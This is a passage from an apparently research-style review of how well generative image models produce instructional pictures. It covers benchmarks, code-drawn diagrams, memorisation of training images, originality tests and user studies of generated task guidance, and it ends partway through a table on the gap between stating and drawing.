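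Newer models have had mixed results. In *Widely available, general-purpose generative AI applications for radiology education*, eight radiologists assessed synthetic scans of children's heads and necks as teaching material. For 19 of 22 scenarios, GPT-5 produced an image that at least one radiologist considered good enough. More than three quarters of the radiologists accepted the same image in only four scenarios, which involved skull fractures and bleeding around the brain. The count is also generous because it depends on the best image for each scenario, and a student would not know which one that was.

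Having a model check the pictures may not solve the problem. According to the biomedical review, ChatGPT-4o rated AI-generated illustrations of corneal procedures more favourably than human reviewers did.

The critique *Beyond Pattern Recognition* argues that image generators are fundamentally unsuited to anatomical illustration because they match statistical patterns and have no knowledge of how a body works, but it leaves open whether future systems could overcome this. The large improvement on infographics from Nano Banana to Nano Banana Pro suggests that at least some factual errors are not inherent to image generation. But the infographic prompts supplied all the facts, whereas an anatomical illustration often depends on facts missing from the prompt.

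### Drawing pixels or writing code

A general-purpose model can also write code that draws the diagram. Two common formats are SVG, which describes shapes and text by their coordinates, and TikZ, a drawing language for technical documents. As *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) explains, such code exposes the objects, relations and constraints in a diagram for later inspection. This makes several kinds of error easier to check automatically:

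| Possible error | Check on code | Check on pixels |
|---|---|---|
| A missing or misspelled label | Search the text in the file | Read the text with recognition software |
| The wrong number of objects | Count the shapes, if each object is a separate one | Detect every object, including small or overlapping ones |
| A label line that ends in the wrong place | Compare the end of the line with the outline of the part | Trace the line with a vision model |
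| A false relationship | Compare with a trusted reference | Extract the relationship, then compare with a trusted reference |

In the wheel diagram, for example, the line from the word "bead" might end at the point (212, 140). If the shape named "bead" covers that point, the label passes. The check is exact and takes almost no time, but it assumes the model named the shapes correctly. Catching a bead drawn outside the rim would require a separate check of the two parts' positions. *HistGramBench* (2026) uses checks like these on labels and geometric relations when models redraw historical mathematical diagrams in TikZ.

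A program can also check an image's pixels reliably in simple cases, as the counting program in E2V-Bench does. But that program only had to find distinct everyday objects in known arrangements, which is much easier than following thin arrows through a crowded diagram.

Diagrams drawn with code also tend to have more accurate structure. In AIBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash's SVG diagrams scored 80 for connections, five points higher than Nano Banana Pro's pictures, but 12 points lower for visual appeal. When Nano Banana Pro was given the SVG code as a guide, its pictures kept their visual appeal and their score for overall meaning rose from 89 to 92, but their score for phases fell from 83 to 79. In *Text to Automata Diagrams* (2026), diagrams of simple abstract machines got an average rating of 4.65 when a model wrote TikZ code and 3.6 when it generated the image directly.

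The largest difference is in E2V-Bench, where a program that assembled pictures from icons got 98.3% right. But people had written the program's drawing rules, and it received the exact quantities in a structured form, so the result shows only that the task is easy for ordinary software with the right instructions. A language model writing its own code might not do as well.

*Math-Vision Diagrams* (Kashyap, Byadarhaly and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that wrote code and two that generated images on the same 2,920 prompts for mathematical diagrams. The edges in Gemini 3.1 Pro's diagrams matched the reference pictures best, but only 70.7% of its code produced a picture. The two image generators, Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2, almost always produced a picture, but the edges matched somewhat less well. GPT-5.4 often miscalculated coordinates, so its code ran but drew incorrect diagrams.

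These scores measure how closely a diagram resembles one reference picture, so a correct diagram with a different layout would lose points. Kashyap and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence of whether the code ran than of whether the diagrams were mathematically right.

Code that runs can still produce a layout that is hard to read. *VFIG* (2026), a paper on converting complex figures into SVG, reports that the most common faults were overlapping content and out-of-scale arrows. Code is also less suitable for pictures that depend on texture or illustration. SVG suits a labelled cross-section of a tyre, but probably not a picture of a hand easing a lever under the bead.

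### Developers' claims and independent tests

OpenAI has repeatedly presented its image models as tools for explaining things. When it launched Images 2.0 in April 2026, it wrote that an image "can explain a mechanism" (eWeek, *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation*). The model's thinking mode could also turn uploaded documents into infographics. In September, OpenAI said that Images 2.5 was more accurate when images included real-world information and could handle more complex layouts. Its launch post gives no figures for either improvement.

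Most independent tests are of earlier models. OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) introduced GPT Image 1.5 as the company's flagship image generator. It completed 12% of infographics without an error in IGenBench and answered about half of AIBench's questions on connections correctly. Images 2.5 could be far more accurate and still make mistakes in most infographics, since even tripling GPT Image 1.5's share of error-free ones would bring it to only 36%.

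The published results from MMMG, ImagenWorld, IGenBench, AIBench and E2V-Bench do not include Images 2.0 or any later OpenAI image model. Kashyap and colleagues' August 2026 test included newer models, but its only image generators were Google's. OpenAI's claim of better infographic accuracy is plausible, given how much Google's models improved between two versions, but these benchmarks cannot confirm it or measure the improvement.

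## Can models illustrate procedures and settings they have not seen?

People have photographed banana bread, folded T-shirts and tyre changes thousands of times, so a model that draws them correctly may be relying on images in its training data. It cannot do so for a device or method that has no published illustration. Good evidence shows that models can draw familiar actions in new surroundings, but the evidence is weaker for unusual arrangements and almost absent for procedures that nobody has illustrated.

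### Degrees of originality

| What is new | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the drawing | A fresh picture of a standard tube change | No close match in the training data |
| The scene | The same tube change on the user's own wheel, from their photo | A photo the model cannot have seen, and a result that shows the right action on the objects in it |
| The combination of steps | A tube change on a home-made cart whose wheel attaches with a camera-tripod clamp | Training data that contains each step but never the combination |
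| The procedure | The assembly of a newly invented valve | A procedure that nobody had published in pictures when training ended, and experts who know the correct result |

Only developers can search their training data in full, so outsiders must approximate this evidence, for example by using objects made after a model's release. *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (2026), a robotics paper, has a useful design for testing new combinations. It held out ten pairings of pick-up and put-down locations that had appeared separately in the robot's training but never together, and ten two-step tasks made up of skills the robot had already learned. The paper tested robot actions, but a study of pictures could use the same approach.

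### When models copy training images

The early evidence of copying concerns image generators that predate native image generation. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) documents cases in which Stable Diffusion copied its training data, and raises the possibility that a seemingly new picture is a collage of several old ones. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports a systematic search for copies. According to *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) and *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), the researchers chose captions of images that occurred many times in the training data, generated 500 pictures per prompt and looked for near-duplicates. They recovered 1,280 training images from models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. Images with more duplicates in the training data were easier to extract, and removing duplicates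 reduced copying.

Removing duplicate training images did not eliminate copying. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4, among others. Some were "template verbatims", which reproduce most, but not all, of a training image. A model could likewise copy a photo from a repair manual and change only the colour of the tyre.

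Detectors usually measure how similar a generated picture is to a training image and report a copy above some threshold. The difficulty is deciding how much similarity to expect without copying. Any picture of a tube in a tyre will be closer to a manual's photo of a tube than to a random photo. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, found that comparisons with random images produced 596 false alarms among 2,365 control images. Their own method uses control images that the model has not memorised and generates pictures for them in the same way as for the suspected image. If the suspected image has similarity score s and there are N controls, then

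p = (1 + number of controls that score at least s) / (N + 1)

A small p means such a high score is rare without copying. After correcting for the number of images tested, Majhi and Bagchi confirmed copying for 36 of 61 images that a benchmark lists as memorised by Stable Diffusion.

They also trained small models on image sets of different sizes and generated 500 pictures from each. The model trained on 100 images produced 483 copies, and the one trained on 500 produced 103. Two models trained on 1,000 images produced two and six copies, and the one trained on 5,000 produced none. This suggests that copying declines as the training set grows, but training a 1,000-image model for three times as long raised its count to 24 copies. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) cautions that the copy rates it measured on a small dataset probably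 understate the real rates.

These results come from older or much smaller models. Even a perfect search of a current model's training data would show only that a drawing was new. The model could still have seen thousands of other pictures with the tube, rim and valve in the same arrangement.

### Why popular tutorials make poor tests of originality

Most benchmarks for step sequences draw on the same sources as the training data. StackedDiffusion, ShowHowTo and UEval all rely on wikiHow or web videos, and general-purpose models were probably trained on public internet data that covers many of the same tasks.

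Testing a model on tasks excluded from its training data only partly shows whether it can illustrate unfamiliar procedures. Souček and colleagues drew their test tasks from the same pool as their training data, so even if a particular kind of bread never appeared in training, other kinds almost certainly did. A model could illustrate the new recipe by recalling what dough usually looks like at each stage or by working out the effect of each instruction, and a correct picture would not show which it had done.

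ShowHowTo often drew common objects correctly but sometimes put rare ones, such as electrical components, in physically impossible configurations. We would expect this from a model that depends on having seen many examples, but electrical components are also harder to draw than a bowl of dough.

### New scenes, known actions

Scene-conditioned generation seems to offer better evidence that models can construct images rather than recall them. Wu and colleagues photographed their own workspace, so the training data almost certainly contained no picture of those objects in those positions. A correct goal image has to show the right brick on the right plate from that camera's viewpoint. But every task came from a YouTube tutorial, so the training data may have shown the action, and the model may only have had to transfer it to new objects.

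The model has constructed a new image, but this doesn't show that it can work out an unfamiliar action. The matcha error, in which the model drew the drink in the glass instead of the bowl, may even be a sign of recall, because lattes usually end up in a glass. But one picture is weak evidence, and the model may have confused the two containers.

Models also have trouble showing the actions in laboratory procedures, which are less familiar than cooking. *LabInstruct* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight video models a starting image of a real workspace and a written instruction for each of 204 tasks. On tasks with four to ten actions, a model judge scored the videos 83–96 out of 100 for keeping objects consistent but only 36–67 for showing the actions correctly. The starting images come from public videos and research datasets, so the scenes may not have been new to the models.

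Researchers can also test a generated image by giving it to a simulated robot as a goal. Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, found that a robot's success depended strongly on whether the picture showed the right object in the right final state (a correlation of about 0.9) and hardly at all on photorealism. In one simulator, robots completed 4.4% of five-step chains with pictures from Gemini 3 Pro Image and 30.9% with pictures from a smaller model fine-tuned on robot recordings. Gemini's pictures worked best on a second benchmark, which had only single-step tasks.

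The smaller model may have done better partly because it was familiar with the simulator, but it also predicted where each object would end up before drawing the result. *SAGE* (2025) reports that two earlier goal-image generators often misinterpreted task descriptions that were new to them.

### Unusual arrangements

A sharper test is to request an image for which the usual picture would be wrong. Clocks suit this test because advertisements nearly always show them at 10:10, and the correct hand positions for any other time are unambiguous. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked image models for three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The table shows the results for 20 current models on one platform.

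| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time specified | – | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Position of each hand described in words | 30% | 18% |
| The same description with a drawn diagram (18 models) | 75% | 2% |

Describing the clock hands precisely worked no better than giving the time. In an earlier pilot, six images had the requested time written on the dial, but the hands still showed 10:10. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) found the same bias toward 10:10 with a wider range of requested times. That was the time shown on 48% of Flux.2's readable clocks and 47% of Nano Banana's.

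The averages combine very different results from individual models. Two models, listed on the platforms as GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst and presumably versions of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5, drew every requested time correctly from text alone. Nano Banana Pro drew all three clocks correctly in only three of 27 images when the times were given in digits. The bias is therefore not inherent to image generation, and results for older models may understate what current ones can do. But Cazzaniga tested only three clock times, and a developer could fix a well-known problem with clocks without improving how a model draws other unusual arrangements.

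Removing the left pedal of a bicycle poses a similar problem in practice, because it unscrews clockwise, unlike most threaded parts. A model that defaults to the usual direction would draw the arrow backwards. Attaching a diagram might help, as it did with the clocks, but the diagram already contains the answer. This would test whether the model can transfer an arrangement to a new picture, and the user would still need someone to draw the diagram.

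### Changed rules

*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests models on scenarios where a law of nature or society has changed. It uses 1,092 scenarios in three versions. The first follows the ordinary law, the second changes the law and describes the visible result, and the third changes the law but leaves the model to work out the result. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, Nano Banana Pro scored 0.93, 0.76 and 0.67 out of 1 on the three versions. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.90, 0.74 and 0.56, and the open model FLUX.2-dev scored 0.83, 0.48 and 0.29.

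The drop in score between the last two versions matters most for originality. Someone with an unfamiliar device may be able to explain how it works but not know what each stage should look like, so the model has to infer the appearance. The strongest models kept much of their score, but the scores are averages that include partial credit, so they don't measure the share of pictures that were correct.

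Two further experiments suggest that the open models tested have much more difficulty working out what a rule implies than putting unusual things together. When the researchers asked for rare pairs of objects, scores fell from 0.92–0.99 to 0.80–0.90. When they tested rules with simple symbols, the models scored 0.19–0.61 on ordinary rules and 0.07–0.53 on changed ones. The tasks and scoring differed between the experiments, so the comparison is rough.

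### Answering by drawing

Spatial tests come closer to this kind of inference. *Show, Don't Tell* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduced SpatialGen-Bench, which has 470 questions about images. The model draws its answer in a fixed format, such as a point, a shaded region or a path. For most tasks, a program converts the drawing into an answer and applies the original benchmark's scoring rule. GPT Image 2 was the best image model.

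| Ability | Example | GPT Image 2 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Judging which object is closer | 70 | 97 |
| Understanding | Imagining the scene from another viewpoint | 47 | 86 |
| Reasoning | Predicting a new state, or whether an object will fit | 42 | 78 |
| Interaction | Finding where to hold an object | 57 | 88 |

Across all the image models, 88% of unsuccessful answers were readable but wrong. Poor drawing therefore seldom made an answer unreadable, although it could still put a mark in the wrong place. The weak results on viewpoint and changes of state suggest that models may struggle with unfamiliar assembly tasks, which often involve both. However, the questions came from public benchmarks, so they do not strictly test how models handle new material.

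Puzzles leave less room for approximate answers. *GenPuzzle* (Zhao, Song and Wang, 2026) tested three models on 2,005 problems to solve by drawing, including mazes, tangrams and matchstick equations. Seedream 5.0 Pro scored 40.6 out of 100, Nano Banana 2 scored 32.4 and GPT Image 2 scored 29.4. Seedream scored 96 on small Sudoku grids, but models often failed on mazes and matchsticks, where they had to make a precise change and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. Models would need to do the same to illustrate an instruction to move one part of a mechanism.

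In an earlier test, *Blueprint-Bench* (2025), image models were no better than language models at turning photographs into accurate spatial representations, and both did much worse than people. None of these tests included GPT-Image-2.5 or Nano Banana 3, and the clock results show that a newer model can perform very differently.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to test directly whether a model can illustrate a procedure that has no published illustration. For a convincing experiment, engineers could design new small latches, clamps and couplings, keep them offline and write assembly instructions for each. The model would get the instructions and a photo of the separate parts, with web search turned off and no picture of any later stage.

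Each new device would need a familiar counterpart with a similar number of parts and equally visible connections. Otherwise, a lower score could mean only that the new device was harder to draw. The test should also include pairs of devices that look alike but work differently, such as two caps that tighten in opposite directions. A model that relied on the usual picture would draw both caps turning the same way.

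People who had assembled the devices would grade the pictures without knowing which model produced them, and count the fully correct sequences. The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose a model got 60% of familiar sequences right and 40% of new ones. With 20 independent sequences in each group, the standard error of the difference would be about 15 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points could easily be due to chance. With 100 in each group, the standard error would be about 7 points.

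The devices would still contain screws, hinges and springs that the model had seen, so the researchers should publish the closest existing illustrations they could find. They would also need new devices for the next round, because developers might train later models on the published results.

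## Do people do tasks better with generated pictures?

Few studies have measured whether people do tasks better with generated pictures. In the most direct experiment, people did household tasks somewhat better, though no faster, with images and videos generated from their own workspace than with material from YouTube tutorials. Real recordings that match the user's workspace also improve performance, so the match may matter more than the use of AI. People's own ratings don't reliably predict which instructions help them.

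### Preference and performance

In 2023, Menon and colleagues collected early preference data by showing workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, pairs of illustrated articles and asking which they preferred. In 30% of comparisons, the workers chose StackedDiffusion's article over one that people had written and illustrated. When both articles had the same text, they chose StackedDiffusion's pictures in fewer than 20% of comparisons. This was a good result for its time, but the workers didn't cook anything, so they could have preferred a picture because it looked appetising, even if a cook would have found it useless.

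People can prefer pictures that they perform worse with. Studies of tactical displays for the US Navy, described in an article reposted online as *naive realism* (2023), repeatedly found that users strongly preferred realistic scenes and expected to do better with them, but did worse. The paper *Naïve Realism* confirms this effect in two experiments on understanding terrain.

Those displays were not instructions, but *Does detail matter?* reports a related result for line drawings in user manuals. People worked faster with the amount of detail a graphic designer considered optimal than with more or less. A photorealistic picture of a bicycle wheel shows every spoke and scuff, which may be more detail than someone needs to find the valve hole.

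### An experiment with four household tasks

Wu and colleagues had found errors in most of the images they examined, so it was unclear whether their prototype would help anyone. To find out, they recruited 24 people aged 20 to 32 through university mailing lists. Each person wore an augmented-reality headset and did four tasks: making a strawberry matcha latte, making red-bean mochi (balls of filled rice dough), setting a Western-style dinner table and arranging artificial flowers in a spiral bouquet.

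For two of the tasks, the prototype generated goal images and short videos of the participant's own table during the session, and the headset showed them. For the other two, the headset showed frames and clips that the researchers had cut from popular YouTube tutorials. These covered the same steps, but often with different tools, ingredients and surroundings.

The written steps, narration, layout and controls were the same in both conditions. Each person did each task only once, so nobody could improve by repeating it. For each task, twelve people used generated guidance and twelve used tutorial material. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and conditions. Participants gave a thumbs-up when they considered a step finished.

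Two researchers then marked every step against a checklist, without knowing which guidance the participant had used. A latte step might get a mark for its foam, and a mochi step for round balls of dough. The researchers agreed on 94.5% of their 982 paired judgements and settled the rest by discussion. The table shows the average percentage of criteria that participants met.

| Task | Generated guidance | Tutorial material | Difference |
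|---|---|---|---|
| Bouquet | 100.00 | 87.12 | +12.88 |
| Matcha latte | 91.76 | 80.51 | +11.25 |
| Mochi | 95.56 | 87.50 | +8.06 |
| Table setting | 84.03 | 90.97 | −6.94 |
| Overall | 92.84 | 86.62 | +6.22 |

The researchers estimated an advantage of 7.02 points for generated guidance (95% confidence interval 2.50 to 11.54), after adjusting for the task, the order and differences between participants. The difference was statistically significant overall, but not on any individual task.

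The largest gains came in steps where the right result depended on the participant's own materials. In the last step of the latte, pouring and garnishing, the average score was 91.67 with generated guidance and 61.11 with tutorial material. Nine of 12 people made properly round mochi balls with generated guidance, compared with four of 12 without it. Ten of 12 people made equal portions in both conditions.

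At table setting, though, people did worse with generated guidance than with the tutorial material, mainly because of the dessert cutlery. Ten of 12 people placed the spoon and fork correctly with the tutorial material, but only six of 12 did with generated guidance. Wu and colleagues suggest that a picture of the user's own table helps less here because the correct arrangement is a convention that any good photograph can show. Generating a new picture only adds a chance of getting the convention wrong. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it rests on very few people. If the guidance had no effect, a gap at least as large as ten against six would occur about one time in five.

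Participants took about the same time with generated guidance as with tutorial material. The estimated ratio of times was 0.99, and the data are compatible with anything from 9% faster to 8% slower. Generated guidance clearly saved time only between finishing the physical work and giving the thumbs-up, which took an average of 1.50 seconds, compared with 2.49 seconds with tutorial material. Four participants described using the goal image to check their work, which would explain the difference.

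However, approving a result quickly doesn't show that it is correct. The time savings were clearest in the mochi task, which participants did better with generated guidance, and in table setting, which they apparently did worse. Some people may have checked their tables against a wrong picture and found that they matched.

### What participants thought of it

Participants found generated guidance much easier to relate to their surroundings. They rated how well it matched their workspace at 6.21 out of 7, compared with 4.69 for the tutorial material, and 17 of 24 agreed it took less effort to follow. One participant said they no longer had to "translate" what the video showed into what was on the table.

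Participants gave the two kinds of guidance nearly identical ratings for workload and usability. Overall, 15 of the 24 preferred the generated guidance, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 31% of the time if people had no real preference.

Nine participants trusted the generated guidance more than the tutorials, nine disagreed and six were neutral. Some found the generated guidance credible because it showed their own objects, and one said, "That makes me think this must be how it should be done." But showing a participant's own objects is not evidence that the step is right. Others trusted the tutorials because a real person had performed the steps. One participant found the generated guidance effective but worried about invented details.

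### How they handled errors

Participants reported guidance that seemed incorrect, impossible, outdated or mismatched in 26 of 48 trials with generated guidance and 21 of 48 with tutorial material. The difference was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the two kinds of guidance were equally accurate. A real tutorial clip could count as mismatched because it used different flowers, and people could report only the problems they noticed. The errors in generated guidance included an unexpected bowl in the matcha task and a mochi video with five balls of dough when the text and narration specified four.

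Many errors did little harm because participants recognised them. Six described ignoring a fault and following the part of the guidance that made sense. One said a cup might gain a second handle without affecting the task. Another ignored an extra cup in the guidance because there was only one on the table.

Other participants wondered whether the mistake was theirs. When a rubber band appeared without warning in the flower demonstration, one person went back to check earlier steps. Another treated the goal image as an exact standard, repeating steps until the result matched and feeling nervous when it didn't.

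Participants found believable discrepancies the hardest to resolve. One participant's dough did not seem able to form a ball as large and perfect as the one in the picture. Another did not know how to continue when the matcha went through the sieve less smoothly than in the video. An extra handle is obviously wrong, but a beginner can't tell from a picture of a smooth ball of dough that the target is unrealistic.

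The close match between the picture and the person's own table probably made this problem worse. Someone watching a tutorial expects the bowl to look different from theirs and ignores the difference. But when the picture shows their own bowl, any other change can look like part of the instruction.

Sometimes the generated image and video contradicted each other. One participant would start with the video, turn to the image if the video seemed wrong, and read the text if both seemed wrong. Another followed the video when it conflicted with the goal image, and a third chose the narration over the video. The written steps were reliable in this experiment because the researchers had prepared them in advance. If a model wrote the steps and drew the pictures, the same misunderstanding could appear in both.

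### What the experiment could not separate

No group received only the written steps, so the experiment doesn't show how much the generated guidance added to them, or whether people would have set the table better without it.

Some learning experiments do compare generated pictures with text alone. *GenAIReading* (2025) reports that adding AI-generated images to reading material raised scores on a later test by 4.58%, but understanding a passage is different from carrying out a physical task. *Multimodal instruction with AI-generated images for noun retention*, a study of vocabulary learning, used only images that the researchers had checked by hand, whereas someone who asks a chatbot how to fit an inner tube gets images that nobody has checked.

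Wu and colleagues also showed generated images and videos together. The images were usually ready when a step began, but the videos were ready for only five of 72 bouquet steps and eight of 48 table-setting steps, compared with 48 of 72 matcha steps and 53 of 72 mochi steps. People therefore started most bouquet steps with only a generated picture, the text and the narration, and still met every criterion on the checklist. They rated the generated goal images for the bouquet 4.50 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.58 for the tutorial frames. This suggests that still pictures can help without video, at least when the final arrangement matters most. But people also started most table-setting steps without a video, and scores on that task were lower than with the tutorial material.

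For other steps, eight participants said they needed video, not just a picture, when they were unsure how to perform an action, such as rolling dough or tying a bouquet.

The results may not carry over to harder or riskier tasks, which the researchers avoided. Fourteen of the 24 participants had already used AI for help with physical tasks, which may have made them more receptive to it. The experiment also did not test whether people could repeat the task later without help.

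The most important limitation is that the guidance was both AI-generated and matched to the participant's workspace, while the tutorials were neither.

### Matching the workspace without AI

*Substantial, Decomposable, and Invisible* (Li, Li and colleagues, May 2026) tested the effect of a match using only real recordings. The group is different from the one behind UEval, but one member, Anhong Guo, also worked on the headset experiment. Across two studies, 56 people who were new to the tasks applied a tourniquet and a pressure dressing to a mannequin, and made a pinwheel sandwich and a mug cake.

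In the first study, 16 people did each task twice, once with a popular internet video and once with a matched video that the researchers had recorded in the same booth. The matched video showed the same objects in the same positions, from the participant's point of view. Half the participants used the internet video first. Three experts then graded recordings of every attempt, step by step.

With the matched videos, quality was 11.1% higher and completion time was 15.5% shorter. Applying the tourniquet took 202 seconds on average instead of 329, but the difference for that task alone was not statistically significant.

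Besides the match, the videos differed in narration and editing, and only the recorded ones followed the printed instructions exactly. In the second study, the researchers therefore changed one visual feature at a time. They made five versions of each recording, one fully matched and four with a single mismatch each. Forty new participants each used one version, with eight people per group. The table compares each mismatched version with the matched one.

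| What did not match | Quality | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position or state of the objects | 9.8% lower (significant) | 32% longer |
| Surroundings | 7.4% lower (significant) | 24% longer |
| Camera viewpoint | 6.5% lower | 40% longer |
| Appearance of the objects | 4.5% lower | 42% longer |

Every mismatch was associated with lower quality and longer times, but only two of the eight differences were statistically significant. The groups were small, and the effect on quality varied between tasks, so the ranking of the four features could easily change in a larger study. The quality scores measured how closely people followed the printed steps, not how good the cake was.

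Taken together, the two projects cover three of the four possible combinations:

| | Matches the user's workspace | Does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Real recording | Matched videos of Li and colleagues | Tutorials in both projects |
| AI-generated | Headset guidance of Wu and colleagues | Not tested |

Real recordings improved performance when they matched the workspace, so matching the workspace could explain the whole benefit of the generated guidance. AI errors may even have cancelled out part of the benefit. Testing this would require comparing generated guidance with real recordings of the same workspace, which neither group did. Comparing the sizes of the two improvements can't answer the question either, because the studies used different tasks and scoring.

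The distinction may not matter much to users. Nobody can film an expert in every home, so generating pictures may be the only practical way to match them to the user's surroundings. But the distinction helps predict when generated pictures will be useful. If the benefit comes from the match, they should help most when the user's equipment differs from the tutorial's. Two participants in the headset experiment expected this. One thought generated guidance would suit bicycle repairs with unfamiliar parts, and the other saw less need for it with standardised furniture.

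Li and colleagues also tried four video generators, including Veo 3 and Sora, on steps from their tasks. Three of the four kept the surroundings, objects and their arrangement largely intact. But Veo 3 showed pressure on two parts of the body instead of one, and both Veo 3 and Kling 2.0 folded a tortilla instead of rolling it, as the instructions said to do. These were a few examples from models that developers have since replaced, but a person could follow such a video closely and still get the step wrong.

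### Why ratings can mislead

The participants in the second of these studies did not seem to notice that the mismatches had lowered the quality of their work. Whichever version they used, they gave similar ratings for the videos' clarity, the time saved and the quality of their own work. The group with the largest drop in quality gave the most "strongly agree" answers to the statement that the video improved their performance. When the researchers pointed out the mismatch afterwards, one participant said, "Oh, I didn't even notice that." Another had noticed that the tourniquet was a different model but assumed it made no difference.

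Li and colleagues attribute this to fluency, the tendency to treat material that is easy to follow as a sign that one is doing well. A simpler explanation may be that each participant saw only one version and had nothing to compare it with. In the first study, where everyone used both videos, participants chose the matched one 78% of the time when asked which had improved the quality of their work, but those videos also differed much more than the versions in the second study. With only eight people per group, the second study was too small to establish that the ratings were equal, and the researchers did not test directly whether people could detect a mismatch.

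People also misjudged which features mattered. In interviews after the first study, participants thought the position and state of the objects had little effect on quality, but in the second study, a mismatch in position and state produced the largest drop.

Ratings can also rise without a clear gain in performance. *AI-Generated Avatar Videos for Postoperative Patient Education Among Health Care Workers* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised pilot in which 38 health workers received advice on recovering from surgery. Half read handouts, and half watched videos in which AI-generated presenters covered the same topics. The viewers rated the advice clearer (4.63 against 4.00 out of 5) and the format better for remembering it (4.42 against 3.37). They also scored higher on a quiz (8.89 against 8.21 out of 10), but the difference was not statistically significant.

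This doesn't show that the videos taught people nothing. Let d be the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, a study needs roughly

n ≈ 16 / d²

people in each group. The difference in quiz scores was d = 0.45, which would take about 79 people per group to detect reliably, and the pilot had 19. The difference in ratings for remembering was d = 1.38, which takes only eight or nine. A small study can therefore easily detect that people liked something and miss a moderate effect on what they learned or did.

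Researchers can quickly ask people which pictures seem more helpful, but the answers may reflect how realistic or easy to follow the pictures look. A model judge that agreed perfectly with people's choices would miss the same mismatches that they do. Ratings are more informative when the same person has tried both versions, but researchers should also measure performance, such as steps done correctly or time taken.

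### When the picture is wrong

The greatest concern is that a beginner will follow a wrong picture without noticing. The closest example in the headset experiment is that some people misplaced the dessert cutlery, but Wu and colleagues do not show that these people copied an error from a picture.

Researchers in Shanghai deliberately used wrong pictures to teach eye anatomy. In *Learning ophthalmic anatomy with AI-generated visual resource*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave 121 students a lecture on the eye, followed by one of two ten-minute exercises. Some students labelled ordinary diagrams. Others compared three correct pictures with three faulty ones made with Gemini 3.0 Pro and looked for the error in each faulty picture, such as blood vessels in a part of the retina that should have none. The instructor then explained the right answer. Experts wrote the prompts, but only six of the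 18 candidate pictures were good enough to use.

Students without medical training enjoyed the error-finding exercise more (9.17 against 7.52 out of 10) and thought they had performed better (7.76 against 6.03). They also scored about eight points higher out of 100 on the test, after adjustment for earlier scores, but the difference was not statistically significant. Medical students scored almost the same with either exercise. The researchers assigned whole classes to each exercise, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Above all, the students knew the pictures contained errors and soon learned what they were. The study therefore suggests that faulty pictures can be safe teaching material with an expert in the room, but it doesn't show what happens when someone follows one alone.

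In a larger experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether errors make people use an AI diagram generator less. The 577 participants used a generator with planted errors, at a rate of 10%, 30% or 50%, on either easier or harder diagrams. People used the AI less after seeing more errors. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, although failure on an easy task might seem a stronger warning. People have to notice errors to become cautious in this way, so their caution offers little protection against a mistake that looks right.

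Controlled evidence is even scarcer for tasks in which a wrong picture could cause serious harm. The review *Artificial Intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation training* found only one study that compared AI with traditional teaching. According to *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education*, most direct studies of AI-generated medical illustrations evaluate the models' output without testing whether it helps learners.

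Researchers could run a safer test with the inner tube. They could give some beginners a correct picture of the closed tyre, others a picture with a fold of tube under the bead, and the rest only the written steps. They would then check each wheel for a trapped tube before anyone inflated it.

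## What does image output add to a general-purpose model's abilities?

Image output makes a model's knowledge easier to use, but there is little sign that it makes the model know more or reason better. A model can often describe a step correctly but draw it wrong, and sometimes it draws a step correctly but describes it wrong. Reasoning before drawing usually improves the picture, but it apparently helps least with spatial arrangement, the aspect most important to instructions. Drawing can also help a model solve a problem, though a plausible but wrong picture can be worse than no picture.

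### Three kinds of added ability

If a model has already written correct instructions for replacing an inner tube, a picture may simply present the same information more clearly. The instructions describe the valve going through the rim towards the hub, and the picture shows a beginner what that looks like.

A picture may also contain information that the text doesn't. Written instructions for fitting a tube can omit where the left hand goes, but a realistic picture of someone doing it has to show the hand somewhere. Such details help if they reflect real knowledge but mislead if the model invented them, and a beginner usually can't tell the difference.

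Finally, image output lets a model adapt its instructions to the user's own photo. A written answer can refer to "the lever on your left", but it can't show the user's workbench with the step finished. In the headset experiment, this adaptation was where generated guidance helped most.

None of this requires the model to know more about the task. UEval (Li et al.) also scored the text of models that cannot generate images. Gemma3-27B scored 83.1 out of 100, almost the same as GPT-5-Thinking's 83.8.

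### The gap between stating and drawing

The most direct way to measure the gap is to ask for the same answer in both words and pictures. In *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compiled GapEval, a benchmark of 646 such questions. In one type, the model is given a picture of three ducks and two birds and has to swap the numbers, either in words or in a new picture. GPT-5-mini marked the answers and agreed with people on 92% of a sample of 200. The table shows the percentage of questions each system answered correctly in words, in a picture and in both.

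| Kind of question | GPT models: words / picture / both | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image: words / picture / both |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 96 / 68 / 67 | 95 / 63 / 59 |
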